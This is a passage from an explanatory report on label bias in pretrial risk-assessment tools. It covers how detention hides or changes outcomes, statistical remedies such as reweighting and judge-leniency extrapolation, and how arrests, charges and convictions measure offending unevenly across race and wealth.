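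They also suspect that detention has removed many high-risk people from the data, which would distort any estimate of how well the scores work. The two-year rule probably makes the score look more accurate than it was, because it removes people with long stays in custody mainly when they have no new charge. If high scorers tend to stay longer, as the correlation with length of stay suggests, the rule removes a larger share of the high scorers who did not reoffend than of the low scorers who did not.

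Much of the critique concerns how computer scientists publish. Reviewers expect a new method to be tested on the same data as earlier ones, so leaving out a popular dataset can get a paper rejected. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that reviewers request, which encourages them to use any free dataset that records race. Once an influential paper has used a dataset badly, other researchers repeat the experiment so that their results can be compared. Bao and colleagues recommend using well-designed simulations for general tests of an algorithm, and collaborating with criminal-justice researchers on any study that claims to be about courts.

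The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that the popular datasets come from human processes and contain groups with different outcome rates, and that using them signals that researchers did not invent the data to suit their algorithm. A simulation can't give that assurance, because its author chooses how the errors arise. But the true outcomes in a simulation are known, so it can show whether an algorithm that looks fair on faulty labels is also fair when measured against the true outcomes. The COMPAS file can't be used for that test, because nobody knows which of its labels are wrong. The survey credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but repeats the advice against using it to demonstrate new methods.

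Researchers who still use the file have to make the corrections themselves. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets, nobody has updated it since 2017, two years before Barenstein reported the cut-off mistake. Software can pass the mistake on without warning. The Responsibly toolkit, for example, applies ProPublica's filters automatically when a user loads the data, leaving 6,172 people with a recidivism rate of 45.5%.

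## Outcomes that detention hides or changes

Instead of release, a developer can predict what happens afterwards, such as a missed court date or a new charge, but detention hides these outcomes for people who stay in jail. It also changes what later happens to the people it holds, including whether a court convicts them.

### The missing term

Let Y = 1 mean that a person would miss court or have a rearrest if released and, as before, let D = 1 mean that the person stayed in jail. Among people with the same recorded features x, the true risk is a weighted average of two groups:

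P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, x) · P(D = 0 | x) + P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x) · P(D = 1 | x).

Court data give the shares of defendants released and detained and the failure rate of those released, but not P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x), the rate at which detained defendants would have failed if released. Training a model only on released defendants means assuming that this rate equals the failure rate of released defendants with the same x.

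Suppose 100 people have identical records, but half have a 10% risk of failing if released and half have a 40% risk. A judge can tell them apart by something not in the file, such as whether a relative came to court, and releases only the lower-risk 50. Five of them fail, so the data show a risk of 10%, but the true rate for people with this record is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

Unpaid bail can distort the data less than a skilled judge does. If the 50 people in jail were there only because they couldn't afford bail, and money had nothing to do with risk, the released half would be a fair sample and the data would show 25%. In practice, poverty may well make it harder to get to court, in which case the released group again looks safer than the whole group.

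Detention also hides outcomes in places where courts rarely require money bail. In Washington, D.C., the share of adult defendants whom judges detained after a detention hearing recently rose from 51% to 65%, according to the city's Criminal Justice Coordinating Council (CJCC, 2025). The council can count rearrests only among people who were released. Among defendants facing violent or dangerous charges whom judges first held and later released, it counted 11 rearrests (6%) before an emergency law known as PPSEA and 17 (5%) between that law and the next one, Secure DC. These counts are too small to show a trend. Even with larger counts, a fall in the rate after judges began detaining more people could simply mean that they were releasing a lower-risk group.

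### Reweighting the released

The simplest remedy is to estimate each person's chance of release from the recorded features and weight each released person by one divided by that chance. If judges release a quarter of the people with a certain record, each released person counts four times, once for themselves and three times for people who were detained.

This works if people with the same record are equally risky whether or not the judge released them. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding. The assumption fails in the example. All 100 people have the same record, so each of the 50 released gets a weight of 2 and the estimate stays at 10%.

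De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out that reweighting also fails for people whom every judge detains, even when the data contain everything the judge knew. In the Pennsylvania comparison of labelling methods, reweighting changed the predictions very little. This could mean that there was little bias to remove, or that reweighting on the recorded features could not remove it.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

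Where a rota assigns similar defendants to different judges, a lenient judge's cases reveal outcomes that a strict judge would have hidden.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and proposed contraction, a way to test a model using only observed outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 27 of them fail, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and 22 fail. The analyst uses the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 releases and counts them as detained, along with the ten the judge detained. If seven of the model's ten picks failed, the remaining 80 releases include 20 failures, compared with the strict judge's 22.

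Contraction assumes that the two judges' defendants are comparable. It can only test rules that release fewer people than the most lenient judge does, so a developer can't use it to learn whether the last ten defendants could safely have been released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges, partly by using the quasi-random assignment of cases. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. In the 24.7% and 41.9% results, "crime" mainly means failure to appear, the only risk New York law then let judges consider.

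Contraction alone cannot support the simulated 41.9% cut in jailing, because a cut that large means releasing many people whom judges detained. No record shows what those people would have done if released. The simulation has to estimate their outcomes, so its result depends on how well the recorded features stand in for what the judges saw.

### Estimating what happens if everyone goes home

If one judge released every defendant, that judge's failure rate would be the true rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but an analyst can estimate the true rate by plotting each judge's failure rate against the share released and extending the line to 100%.

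In the example, the strict judge releases 50 of the 100 people, and 10% of those released fail. Suppose two more lenient judges see similar groups and also release the safer people first. The failure rate would be about 18.6% for a judge who releases 70 people and 23.3% for one who releases 90. A straight line through the rates for the judges who release 50 and 90 gives an estimate of 26.7% at full release. A line through the rates for the two most lenient judges gives 25.7%, closer to the true 25%. The method works best when some judges already release nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to extend as far beyond the data.

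The New York study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applies this idea to 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. It counts a missed court date or a rearrest before the case ends as a failure. The table uses the study's preferred curve, which gives most weight to judges near the lenient end. The second and fourth rows are calculated from its published figures.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
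|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Failure rate among those released | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated failure rate if everyone were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Implied failure rate of those detained | 61% | 67% |

Without a correction, the predictions of a model trained on released defendants would therefore be about 8 points too low on average for white defendants and 10 points too low for black defendants.

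The last row is much less certain than the others. Fitting a straight line instead of the preferred curve gives overall rates of 33.8% and 40.0%. These imply that 58% of detained white defendants and 55% of detained black defendants would have failed, which reverses the order of the two groups. Because detained people are a minority, a small change in the estimate for all defendants produces a large change in the estimate for those detained.

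The method requires that cases be assigned to judges at random, at least among cases in the same court and period. It also assumes that judges affect failure only through release, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the most lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues tested the last assumption indirectly. They predicted failure from recorded features, which are available for everyone, then hid the predictions for detained people and tried to recover the overall average by extrapolation. The estimates were close. The confidence interval included the true average for black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants.

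### How much of the release gap remains at equal risk

Arnold and colleagues wanted these rates to compare white and black defendants who posed the same risk. A raw gap in release rates can arise even if a judge treats equally risky people alike. Suppose a judge releases 80% of those who would not fail and 50% of those who would, whatever their race. The judge then releases 71% of a group in which 30% would fail, and 68% of a group in which 40% would fail.

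The estimated failure rates allow us to remove this part of the gap. Of all white defendants, 56.3% were released and did not fail, and an estimated 65.4% would not fail if released. So judges released 0.563 / 0.654 = 86% of the white defendants who would not fail. The same calculation gives 82% for black defendants. Among defendants who would fail, judges released 59% of those who were white and 53% of those who were black.

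The two differences average about 4.7 points when weighted by how common failure is, out of a raw gap of 7.2. The study also adjusts for court and period, which gives 4.2 points out of 6.8, or 62%. That 62% is the basis for the statement that about two-thirds of New York's release gap is due to the disparate impact of release decisions. Linear and quadratic extrapolations put the share at 79%.

Disparate impact here means different release rates for people with the same potential to fail. A judge can produce it without intending to discriminate or considering race, for example by relying on criminal records that reflect heavier policing. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for criminal record and type of charge, the 4.2-point disparity shrank by 17%, which suggests that those characteristics account for some of it.

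The finding is fairly robust to errors in the estimated risks. If the white failure rate is 34.6%, the disparate impact would vanish only if the black rate were 51.6%, a gap of 17 points instead of the estimated 9. A more basic limitation is that failure includes rearrest. If police are quicker to arrest black defendants for the same conduct, the study counts them as riskier and so attributes too little of the release gap to disparate impact.

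Ability to pay also affects the result, because the study counts a defendant who paid bail as released and one who did not as detained. Some of the 4.2 points could therefore come from differences in wealth between equally risky defendants given the same bail. Arnold and colleagues report that their main finding holds under other definitions of release, so ability to pay is unlikely to explain all of it.

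### The same test for an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a model on the released defendants in the same New York data. It used current charges and criminal history, but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set the cut-off so that the model would release 73% of defendants, as the judges did.

The model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential to fail. That difference was 76% of the model's raw gap of 10.4 points, and nearly twice the judges' gap of 4.2 points. A simpler model, similar to a common points-based tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

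The model and the judges differ mostly on people who would fail. The published estimates imply that the model would release 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of black defendants, compared with the judges' 59% and 53%. Among people who would not fail, the model's rates are about 85% and 83%, close to the judges'. A fairness test limited to people who would not fail could therefore miss the model's larger racial gap.

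Arnold and colleagues also measured the model's gap using released defendants alone, as an analyst without their method would have to. The gap was 1.2 points lower, and they concluded that selective labels cause little bias in this measure. That is encouraging for comparisons between groups in New York, but it doesn't make the risk scores accurate, because the failure rates for both groups are too low by 8 to 10 points.

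The same figures allow a rough check on the hope that algorithms can greatly outperform judges. Under the judges, about 21.8% of all defendants were released and then missed a court date or were rearrested. The estimates imply about 21.9% under the model, which is no improvement. This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because the comparison has sampling error and also counts rearrests. But it is a reason to read the "up to" in their results as marking an upper limit, and to check how any such study filled in the missing outcomes.

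### Allowing for what judges know

Most courts don't have many judges to compare. An analyst can still bound the failure rate by counting everyone in jail first as a non-failure and then as a failure, but these bounds can be very wide. In the example, the true failure rate could be between 5% and 55% based on the strict judge's cases. The judge who releases 90 people sees 21 failures, which narrows the range to between 21% and 31%.

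In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) sought a narrower range without relying on a lenient judge. They assume that a hidden factor, such as a defendant's demeanour, influences both the judge's decision and the chance of missing court. Their statistical model covers many possible strengths for these influences, gives less weight to those that fit the data poorly, and produces a range of likely results for any proposed release rule.

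They applied it to the 165,000 nonviolent cases used to develop the simple points rule based on age and missed court dates. For rules that release almost everyone, the usual estimate of missed appearances fell below the range, as expected if judges had set bail for people who were riskier than their records suggested. The range widened as a rule moved further from the judges' actual decisions. Some rules still released more people than the judges did and had fewer missed appearances.

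Jung and colleagues tested their ranges by generating artificial outcomes for the same defendants, so that they knew the true result, and then hiding most of the recorded features. Their ranges contained the true result at all three levels of concealment. An older method, which assumes that the hidden factor can at most double or triple the odds, often missed it. The test was severe, since one version hid everything except age, but it suggests that a published sensitivity check can give false reassurance if the analyst assumes too small a hidden influence.

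Information hidden from the analyst can even reverse a ranking of groups by risk. In an example from the paper, judges release old people and young women but require bail from young men, the riskiest group. An analyst who sees only age finds a failure rate of 10% among released old people and 5% among released young people, and concludes that the young are safer. If half of the young people are men with a 35% risk, the true rate for the young is 20%. Jung and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon, and argue that hidden information usually affects rankings less than the risk estimates themselves.

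*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new work by Ben-Michael and co-authors on evaluating systems under selective labels. The work replaces some informal evaluation methods with more rigorous estimates and applies them to a criminal-justice case.

### Detention makes convictions more likely

These remedies are all meant to estimate what a person would have done if released. But many labels come from the court case itself or from people who were jailed and later released. Although these labels exist, detention may have changed them.

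People jailed before trial are more likely to be convicted. This could be because detention itself makes conviction more likely, or because judges detain people with stronger evidence against them. Judge rotas help separate the two explanations when they assign similar defendants to strict and lenient judges. Suppose strict judges detain 10 more of every 100 defendants than lenient judges do, and courts later convict 1.4 more of every 100. If the bail judge affects the verdict only through detention, then being detained raised the conviction rate of those 10 people by an average of 14 percentage points (1.4 / 10).

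Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, found that release before trial in Philadelphia and Miami reduced the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points. It reduced the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points, so pleas account for about three-quarters of the effect. The data cover more than 420,000 defendants, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Dobbie and colleagues think that jail weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations, since someone held on a minor charge may be able to go home by pleading guilty instead of waiting in jail for a trial.

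Other studies find effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) estimates that detention in Philadelphia raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 50%. Guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have avoided conviction made up 5.3 of those points.

Lum and Baiocchi (2017), in *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants*, studied only clients of a public defender, 12% of whom reported any income. They paired people of the same sex who faced the same charge in the same area and were similar in other ways, but who went before judges of different strictness. For every 100 people who had bail set only because they went before a stricter judge, there were 34 additional guilty findings (95% confidence interval 20 to 49). The estimate measures the effect of setting bail, whether or not the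 client could pay it. It would be wrong only if cases were not distributed fairly by chance and some hidden factor raised both the odds of going before a strict judge, by about a third, and the odds of conviction, by about half.

Lum and Baiocchi suggest that their figure is higher because their defendants were especially vulnerable. That is plausible, though the studies' samples and methods also differ. Like the earlier estimates for money bail, all three apply only to borderline defendants.

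### How wealth enters a reconviction label

Detention affects reconviction, which a developer might choose as a label because it excludes mistaken arrests. After a new arrest, a judge again sets bail, the person again pays it or stays in jail, and staying in jail makes conviction more likely.

Whether a defendant is exposed to this effect can depend on a small sum of money. In Philadelphia, a defendant with bail of $500 had to deposit $50. *Distortion of Justice* reports that only 51% of people with bail of $500 or less paid within three days, and that 25% were still in jail when their cases ended. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) gives the average income of people detained in Philadelphia and Miami as $4,524 a year.

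The payment rates used earlier, 40% for poor and 90% for better-off defendants, show how far this could distort the label. Suppose that 30% of each group has a new arrest, that judges set bail every time, and that courts convict half of the people who are free. If detention adds 14 points to the chance of conviction, the reconviction rates are

The result is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.14) = 17.5% for the poor and 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.14) = 15.4% for the better-off.

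With Stevenson's 6.6 points, the rates are 16.2% and 15.2%, even though both groups had the same number of arrests and, by assumption, equally strong cases against them. This error makes the poor look at most 1.14 times as risky, whereas using detention as the label made them look six times as risky. Reconviction is therefore a far better label than release, at least for avoiding bias by wealth.

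A defendant detained because he could not pay bail may get a higher risk score in later cases. If the detention leads to a conviction, tools such as the Public Safety Assessment count it as a prior conviction in the next score. Some tools also include employment, which detention can affect. Dobbie and Yang estimate that detention reduces formal employment by nearly 10 percentage points, and that being held for just three days costs a person about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, although they warn that the estimates are noisy.

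### Crime prevented in custody and crime afterwards

Detention does prevent some offences. In their 2016 working paper, Dobbie and colleagues report that detention reduced pretrial crime and missed court dates. In the published version, however, they find no net effect on future crime. Additional offences later probably offset those prevented before the case ended, perhaps because people had lost jobs or been convicted.

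If so, the follow-up period determines which effect a label records. The figures here are invented, but they follow the same pattern:

| Period in which rearrests count | Released at once | Held until the case ends |
|---|---|---|
| From arrest to the end of the case | 10% | 0% |
| After the case ends | 20% | 30% |
| Both periods | 30% | 30% |

Detained people look safe if only the first period is counted and dangerous if only the second is. The total looks unaffected, even though detention changed both parts of it. The total is a sensible outcome for studying a policy's overall effect, and Data Collaborative for Justice (2023) counted recidivism both before and after the case ended in its evaluation of New York's bail reform. But a judge deciding on release needs the 10% figure, which cannot be obtained from the records of detained people.

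The COMPAS file leaves days in custody out of the follow-up time, but this cannot adjust for how detention changes a person's behaviour after release, for example because he lost his job while in jail. Two men with the same record and the same number of days out of custody may have different labels because one of them spent three months in jail first.

Evidence on prison sentences is more divided. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021) found that people given a year in prison were 8.5% less likely to be arrested for a felony within eight years of sentencing, and 17% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Those eight years include the months they spent locked up, so part of the difference may be crime that prison prevented at the time. Roodman (2017) reviewed US research in *Aftereffects* and accepted that custody prevents crime while it lasts, but concluded that more time inside typically leads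 to more crime afterwards.

A year in prison after conviction differs from a few days or weeks in jail before trial, so neither finding establishes what pretrial detention does. The disagreement still affects how a developer can correct the labels. If jail made everyone more likely to reoffend by the same amount, subtracting that amount would be enough. But if jail makes some people more likely to reoffend and deters others, the correction has to differ from person to person, and the judge-based studies estimate only an average for borderline cases.

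## Arrest as a measure of offending

Rearrest is the usual alternative to release as a label. Unlike release, it requires police to suspect someone of a new offence. How well it measures offending depends on how often offences lead to arrest, how often police arrest people who committed no offence, and whether either rate varies with wealth, neighbourhood or race.

### From an offence to an arrest

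Suppose the burglary suspect goes home on bail and breaks into another house. He gets a rearrest label only if the police learn of the break-in, link it to him and decide to arrest him. Let d, i and k be the chances of these three steps, each assuming that the earlier ones happened. The chance that an offender gets the label is then

a = d × i × k.

A model's ranking of people by risk can go wrong if any of the three chances differs between groups.

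The police usually learn of a burglary or an assault because someone reports it. Interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey ask a national sample of people aged 12 or over about crimes they experienced in the previous six months, including those the police never heard about. The table shows what share of these crimes came to police attention, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025).

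| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

The figures for robbery and rape changed so much in one year that the survey itself probably explains part of the change. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave half of the sample a new questionnaire, so these estimates come only from the half that received the old one. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, adds that only about 49% of the people selected took part, compared with nearly 90% in 1993, and that the published confidence intervals don't allow for bias from nonresponse.

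Some victims don't report crimes because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble or think the police won't help. A man who hits his brother may therefore be less likely to be labeled a reoffender than one who hits a stranger just as hard. Poverty could raise or lower the chance that an offense leads to arrest. In 2024, people in households with incomes under $25,000 experienced 38 violent crimes per 1,000 people, compared with 22 in households with incomes of $200,000 or more. That gives police a reason to spend time in poor areas, but a victim who distrusts them may not call.

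Drug possession and drunk driving seldom have a victim who calls the police, so discovery depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite a Seattle study that used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that, among people who delivered drugs, black people were more likely to be arrested than white people because the police concentrated on certain places. They also cite a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that, after adjusting for how much people sped, police issued more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others.

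Wealth probably also affects who gets arrested, since someone with a private home can use drugs out of sight of patrols. But police don't choose where to work at random. A study co-written by Roland Neil found that arrests in every city examined were concentrated in a few small areas, which largely matched the areas with the most crime. *Race, Crime, and Police Interaction*, a research review, suggests that concentrated disadvantage may explain a substantial share of the racial disparities in stops and arrests. So a high arrest rate in a poor area can reflect more crime, more police or both.

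Police can identify an offender more easily when the victim has seen him. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that in 67% of nonfatal violent incidents in 2018, victims said they knew or had previously seen at least one of the offenders. Burglary victims often cannot name a suspect. A previous arrest may also help police identify someone, because his fingerprints and photograph are already on file. If so, two people who commit similar burglaries have different chances of being labeled as offenders because of their records.

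The clearance rate, which is the share of known offences that police solve, usually by arresting someone, is much higher for assault than for burglary. Suppose police make an arrest for half of the aggravated assaults they hear about and for one in seven burglaries. At 2024 reporting rates, about 35% of all aggravated assaults and 6% of all burglaries would lead to an arrest. Someone who commits one aggravated assault would then be about six times as likely to get a rearrest label as someone who commits one burglary. A label for "any rearrest" therefore gives more weight to some kinds of offending than to others, whatever the offender's race or income.

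An officer who finds an offender can make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning, which usually leaves no record (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023, *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*).

Police records alone can't show how fairly officers choose whom to investigate. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo point out in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that the records omit people whom officers saw but did not investigate. Suppose officers see 100 white people and 100 black people, and ten in each group are carrying drugs. They search 20 of the white people and 50 of the black people at random, and arrest everyone they catch. On average, they arrest two white people and five black people. The records show that 10% of searches in each group led to an arrest, which looks fair, but a black person carrying drugs is two and a half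 times as likely to be arrested as a white person carrying drugs.

### Arrests of people who did nothing

Police also arrest people who committed no offence, because a witness identified the wrong person or no crime took place. Here b is again the chance that someone who does not reoffend gets a rearrest label. More stops in an area create more chances for such mistakes, so b probably rises with police presence as well.

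A small b produces a larger share of false arrest labels in groups where fewer people reoffend. Suppose police arrest 40% of reoffenders and 2% of everyone else. In a group where 30% reoffend, 12% of the group are reoffenders who get arrested and 1.4% are arrested without having reoffended, so about one in ten arrest labels is false. In a group where 5% reoffend, those shares are 2% and 1.9%, so nearly half of the arrest labels are false.

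The surveys described below are of little use for estimating b, because they trace arrests from offences that victims report and so leave out arrests with no underlying offence.

### Comparing arrests with victims' accounts

Victims of violence can often describe the offender, which gives researchers a measure of offending that does not depend on an arrest. Beck used the 2018 victim survey of 151,055 households to calculate each racial group's share of violent offenders, and compared it with the group's share of people arrested. If police arrest offenders of every race at the same rate, the two shares should match.

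The last column of the table is calculated from Beck's figures. It shows the ratio of arrest share to offender share for black people, divided by the same ratio for white people. A value of 1 means black and white offenders were equally likely to be arrested. "Serious" crimes here are rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault.

| Nonfatal violent crimes | Black share of offenders | Black share of arrests | White share of offenders | White share of arrests | Relative chance of arrest |
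|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.9% | 33.0% | 52.2% | 45.9% | 1.3 |
| All, reported to police | 34.9% | 33.0% | 48.3% | 45.9% | 1.0 |
| Serious | 35.9% | 36.1% | 43.8% | 38.7% | 1.1 |
| Serious, reported to police | 42.8% | 36.1% | 40.9% | 38.7% | 0.9 |

In this table, the share of offenders and the share of arrests differ by a statistically significant amount only for white people in the first row. Beck concludes that police arrested black and white people in proportion to their involvement in serious violent crime.

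The first two rows suggest that the gap for violent crime as a whole arises before police make any arrest. Black people made up 29% of all offenders but 35% of those in incidents that reached the police. One likely reason is that they were involved in a larger share of robberies than of simple assaults, and victims report robbery more often. The second row is the fairer comparison for evaluating police conduct, but a developer who wants to predict offending needs the first row because it includes unreported offenses, which produce no label.

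The match was worse for Hispanic people, who made up 21% of arrests for serious violence but 16% of offenders and 12% of offenders in reported incidents. Beck warns that victims may not have recognised some offenders as Hispanic. Victims could not tell whether offenders were Hispanic in 9% of incidents with one offender and 12% of incidents with several.

Matching shares would also not prove that the labels are right for individuals. If police arrested the wrong person for every robbery, but always someone of the robber's race, the racial shares would still match. National totals can hide local differences that cancel out. The survey has little information about offenders beyond their demographic characteristics, so it can't show whether poor offenders are more likely to be arrested than rich ones.

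### Comparing arrests with what people admit

Another approach is to ask people what offences they have committed and compare their answers with their arrests. This covers crimes that have no victim to interview. Zilka and colleagues used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health to find people who admitted using drugs, selling drugs or driving under the influence in the past year, and estimated how many had been arrested. Black and Hispanic men were more likely to have been arrested than white men who admitted the same kind of offence.

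Some of that difference could come from how often people offended, since a daily user has more chances of being caught than someone who used drugs once. The survey also excludes people in prison and many destitute people, who may be the most likely to be arrested.

*Racial Bias in Criminal Records* (Grunwald, 2024) used data from the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed young people with serious offences on their records and collected both their own accounts of their crimes and their official arrest records. Among subjects with the same number of arrests, Black subjects had committed fewer offences than subjects of other races, which would not be expected if arrests measured offending equally well for everyone. The last column below roughly converts the estimates into arrests per offence.

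| Offence | Offences by black subjects, compared with white subjects with as many arrests | Implied arrests per offence, relative to white subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 53% fewer | 2.1 |
| Violent | 30% fewer | 1.4 |
| Drug | 23% fewer | 1.3 |
| Driving under the influence | 56% fewer | 2.3 |

Hispanic subjects had committed 19% fewer drug offences and 46% fewer driving offences than white subjects with as many arrests.

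Subjects may not report their offences truthfully. If black subjects concealed more of their offences than white subjects did, the method would show a bias in arrests that didn't exist. Grunwald devised a test for this and found little evidence of it, except possibly for drug trafficking. The sample is a bigger limitation, because the subjects were young and police may treat older defendants differently. But the subjects were already known to the courts for serious offences, so they are closer than the general public to the defendants a risk tool scores.

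### Is arrest for violent crime good enough?

Some researchers accept that arrest is a poor measure of drug use and minor offending but think that arrests for violent crime are accurate enough to use. Violent crime usually has a victim, who can often identify the attacker, and police have less freedom to ignore a stabbing than cannabis possession. Several recent evaluations of risk tools have therefore concentrated on violent arrests. The main evidence that these arrests are accurate enough is Beck's comparison.

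Others hold that every arrest record reflects enforcement as well as behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, write that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. This claim is too strong for violent crime, because victims' accounts provide evidence that doesn't depend on an arrest, but Grunwald's result for violent offences supports their general concern.

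Beck and Grunwald disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For all nonfatal violence, including crimes the police never heard about, Beck's figures imply that black offenders were 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as white offenders, and Grunwald's estimate implies about 1.4. The results diverge when the comparison is limited to serious or reported crimes, where Beck's ratios are between 0.9 and 1.1. The sources also differ. Beck relies on reports from victims, who may misjudge an attacker's race, while Grunwald relies on reports from offenders, who may lie about what they did.

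The case for using violent arrests as a measure of offending is strongest for serious crimes that reach the police and for comparisons between black and white people. It is weaker for violence as a whole, and for Hispanic people it depends on how many offenders the victims failed to recognise as Hispanic. A developer who accepts it should count arrests for robbery and aggravated assault rather than for every minor assault. That leaves fewer cases to learn from, because recorded violence is much rarer than recorded offending overall.

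In Grunwald's estimates, the racial difference was smallest for drug offences and much larger for property crime and drunk driving, which also fits poorly with the usual contrast between violent arrests and drug arrests. In this sample, a general rearrest label that excluded drug arrests would still include some of the worst-measured offences.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They report that most tests for racial bias in risk tools effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, and that few researchers have tried to measure how strongly bias in arrest records affects the tools.

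### Charges and convictions

A developer worried about mistaken arrests can use a charge or a conviction as the label instead. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a British tool that Zilka and colleagues studied, was built to predict reconviction.

An example shows the benefits and drawbacks of a stricter label. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people reoffend, with the same arrest rates of 40% for reoffenders and 2% for everyone else. Suppose also that prosecutors charge 80% of the guilty people arrested and half of the innocent ones. Courts then convict three-quarters of the guilty people charged and two of the seven innocent ones.

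| Label | Reoffenders labelled | Reoffenders missed | Innocent people labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 120 | 180 | 14 |
| Charge | 96 | 204 | 7 |
| Conviction | 72 | 228 | 2 |

Using conviction instead of arrest as the label removes 12 false labels but also 48 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whose correct labels are removed. If prosecutors drop cases at random, the remaining convictions still reflect whatever pattern the arrests had. But if better-off defendants are more likely to have charges dismissed or to enter a treatment programme, the conviction label adds a new error that depends on wealth. Zilka and colleagues also expect racial disparities in the step from arrest to conviction.

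Plea bargaining affects which crime is recorded as well as whether there is a conviction. A man who threatened someone with a knife and was charged with robbery may plead guilty to theft, so he is not counted under a label for violent reconviction. Unpaid bail also affects this label, because it keeps defendants in detention, which makes them more likely to plead guilty.

A charge avoids most of these problems because prosecutors usually file it before plea negotiations finish. Using charges also excludes arrests that a prosecutor thinks are too weak to pursue. A charge for a serious violent crime is a reasonable compromise for a developer who needs one record of a new offence, but prosecutors' habits differ between counties, so the same label can mean different things.

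### Rearrest compared with release

A release label and a rearrest label contain different errors, and wealth affects both.

| Source of error | Release or detention as the label | Rearrest as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Money for bail | Separates many of the detained from the released | Changes how long a person is free to be arrested |
| The judge's opinion | Affects the order and so the label | Affects who is free to be arrested |
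| Victims' reporting and police patrols | Matter through the criminal record the judge sees | Affect whether a new offence produces a label |
| Arrest of an innocent person | Can start the case in which the judge rules | Produces a false label |

The main advantage of rearrest is that it responds to what people do after release.

In the earlier example, 30% of both poor and better-off defendants would reoffend if released, but using detention as the label made poor defendants look six times as risky. Suppose police catch 40% of poor reoffenders but only 25% of better-off ones, and arrest nobody by mistake. If everyone were released, 12% of poor defendants and 7.5% of better-off ones would be rearrested, so using rearrest as the label would make poor defendants look 1.6 times as risky.

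Unpaid bail changes these rates. If the developer leaves out the people in jail, the rates among those released are 10.6% and 7.4%, a ratio of 1.4. If the developer keeps them and records "no rearrest", the rates are 7.7% and 7.1%, almost equal. Jail prevents offences that the poor would have committed, while heavier policing leads to arrests for more of those they do commit. These effects happen to offset each other, but would not with different policing or bail amounts, so similar rearrest rates don't show that a label is accurate.

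For rearrest to be as misleading as detention was in the example, police would have to catch poor reoffenders six times as often as better-off ones. The largest racial difference implied by Grunwald's estimates is a factor of 2.3, for drunk driving. Those estimates compare races, not incomes, so the gap between poor and better-off reoffenders could be larger. But a sixfold gap seems unlikely for serious violence, because victims often report it and can often describe the attacker.

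## What label errors do to risk scores and fairness tests

In the examples so far, everyone in a group had the same chance of a wrong label. In court records that chance can differ from person to person, because police catch some offenders more easily than others. Some errors make every risk score too low, while others rank people in the wrong order. Either kind can distort a fairness test that relies on the same records.

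### Recorded rates and true rates

The earlier formula for recorded rates can let the errors vary from person to person. For people with features x, let p(x) be the share who reoffend. Let m(x) be the share of those reoffenders whose offence never reaches the record, and f(x) the share of everyone else who get a record anyway. The recorded rate, which is what a model learns, is

r(x) = p(x)(1 − m(x)) + (1 − p(x))f(x).

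Detention labels fit the same formula. In the bail example, f was 24% for poor defendants and m was 94% for better-off ones.

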